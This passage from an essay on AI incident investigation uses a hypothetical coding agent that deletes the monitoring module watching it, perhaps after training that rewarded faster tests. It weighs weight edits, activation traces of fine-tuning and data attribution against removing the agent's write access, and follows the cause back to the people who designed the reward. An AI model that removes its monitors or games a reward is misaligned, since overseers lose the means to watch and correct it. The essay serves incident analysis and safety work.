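Every layer adds to the same running vector, so a change at one layer can override what another contributed. An edit can therefore alter the answer without touching the layer where the model retrieved it. Restoring an activation is a denoising experiment, so it shows where information is sufficient to produce the answer, not where that information originates.

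Later work suggests that a precise account of the mechanism can help researchers edit a model, even though a map of where the model was sensitive had not. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues separated the components that retrieve a fact from those that merely pass it on to the output. When they edited only the retrieving components, the changes held up better under reworded questions, and further training was less able to bring the old facts back. Choosing components only by their effect on the output gave less durable results.

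An engineer repairing the coding agent faces the same choice. Suppose one set of components recognises the module as a monitor, and another turns any written plan into a command. Editing either set might prevent the deletion in replays of the session. But editing the components that turn plans into commands would damage the agent's ordinary work, and editing those that recognise monitors might only cause the agent to delete monitors by accident. It would be more useful to edit the part that leads from recognising a monitor to removing it, if the model has a separable part that does this.

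Edits can also make a model worse at other tasks. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that some edits noticeably reduce a model's scores on general benchmarks. An investigator would have to test the edited model on unrelated work, on the original incident, and on new code bases where other agents might encounter other monitors, though only the last test is relevant to whether the failure could recur.

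Even a perfect result in the replays leaves a lot of room for failure. If the edited agent deletes the module in none of 100 replays, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, because

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

and an agent with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20. A company that runs 10,000 similar sessions a month could then expect up to 300 deletions. If it takes away the agent's permission to write to the monitor, and the restriction works, it can expect none, whatever the circuit does.

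NASA's guidance allows both repairs. Analysts should at a minimum recommend actions that eliminate the proximate causes, and should also recommend actions that eliminate the root causes or reduce their effects. Similarly, replacing the valve didn't rule out redesigning the rudder system. An edit to the weights can be a reasonable corrective action even when the circuit isn't the root cause, but a developer who offers only that edit is asking the regulator to assume that no backup circuit exists and that no other prompt leads to the same command.

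### From activations back to the training data

If a circuit is an intermediate cause, it may be most useful for showing investigators where to look next. Researchers have tested whether evidence from inside a model can reveal what it was trained on, and in one setting this works very well.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) concerns models that somebody has trained further on a narrow subject. The researchers had the model from before this fine-tuning and the one from after it, but treated the training data as unknown. They ran both models on 10,000 ordinary texts with no connection to the subject. At a layer halfway through the network, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the result at each of the first five tokens:

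δ*ⱼ* = mean(*h*ⱼ after fine-tuning − *h*ⱼ before)

They then interpreted δ by inserting it into a short prompt and recording which words the model was most likely to produce, and by using it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the likely words included "culinary". When steered, the same model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a document about how to bake a cake. A model trained on risky financial advice began recommending growth stocks.

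The team applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To avoid judging the results by eye, they had an agent based on GPT-5 use them to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, the agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

This could help with incidents involving fine-tuned models, which are common because many companies fine-tune a general model on their own material. If a company had trained the coding agent on several thousand examples of engineers removing old modules, a trace of that training might show up even when the model processed unrelated text, such as text about the weather. The investigators would then have a reason to examine those examples, and could fine-tune a fresh copy without them to see whether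 the deletions stopped.

One of the 33 models shows how such a trace can mislead investigators about the training data. The model was trained only on sequences of numbers, which another experiment had found could pass on a preference for cats. The trace brought up "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent concluded that somebody had trained the model on material about cats and pets. A grader gave this answer full marks because the model did like cats. The trace had correctly revealed what the model learned, but an investigator who searched the training data for documents about cats would have found none.

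The method also depends on narrow training. The researchers think the traces are a kind of overfitting, in which the model learns whatever all the examples have in common and applies it everywhere. When they removed the shared direction, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model also learned less of what it was meant to learn. Developers train their main models on very broad mixtures, so a tendency acquired there would probably not leave such a readable trace. The researchers warn against assuming that their artificially trained models resemble models trained more broadly.

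A more direct approach starts from a known component and asks which training examples produced it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a paper from early 2026, does this with influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would differ if one example had counted for more or less. If *f* is some measure of the component's behaviour, *L*(*z*) is the model's error on example *z*, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the final weights, the estimated influence of *z* is

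influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. A training example scores highly if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that strengthens the component.

The researchers studied attention heads in the Pythia models, whose training data is public. They estimated that repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML strongly influenced heads that copy earlier patterns. They tested the estimates by retraining with a small share of the most influential examples removed or added. This changed how the heads developed, while removing or adding random examples did not.

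The copying heads give a constitutive explanation of how the model copies patterns, and the altered training runs add an etiological one by showing what gave the model those heads. An investigator could in principle do the same for the circuit behind the deletion, and would then have tested the link from training to mechanism instead of assuming it. But copying heads appear in nearly every language model, so they can be studied by retraining a small Pythia model, which takes little compute. Investigators won't routinely retrain a frontier model to explain one deleted file. The usual compromise would be to repeat a late and much shorter stage of training, which can show whether that stage contributed to the circuit but provides little evidence about earlier stages.

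### From the training data to the people who chose it

Once investigators find the data, they still have to explain why it was there. Suppose they trace the circuit to a set of coding exercises that gave the model a higher reward the faster the tests ran. Somebody designed that reward, somebody else approved it, and perhaps no one had the job of checking whether a model could earn it by removing safeguards. An analyst following NASA's method would continue along this branch and follow another from the write permission to whoever set the defaults for new agents. Examining the model's activations won't explain either, because the evidence is in meeting notes, change logs and people's memories.

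An earlier mechanistic finding could also be evidence of what the organisation knew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off the tank on most shuttle missions before Columbia's last, and that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. Engineers raised concerns about the foam strike while Columbia was still in orbit, but managers believed that foam could not hurt the shuttle and wanted to keep to the schedule. NASA knew about the shedding, and its decision to accept it became part of the explanation for the accident. The Board warned that another accident was likely unless NASA dealt with the institutional flaws that had persisted since the loss of Challenger in 1986.

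AI developers now examine the internals of their models before release and publish some of what they find. If a developer's researchers had shown before the incident that strengthening the surveillance pattern made the model delete monitoring code, investigators would want to know who had read that result, what they had decided, and why the agent still had write access to its log.
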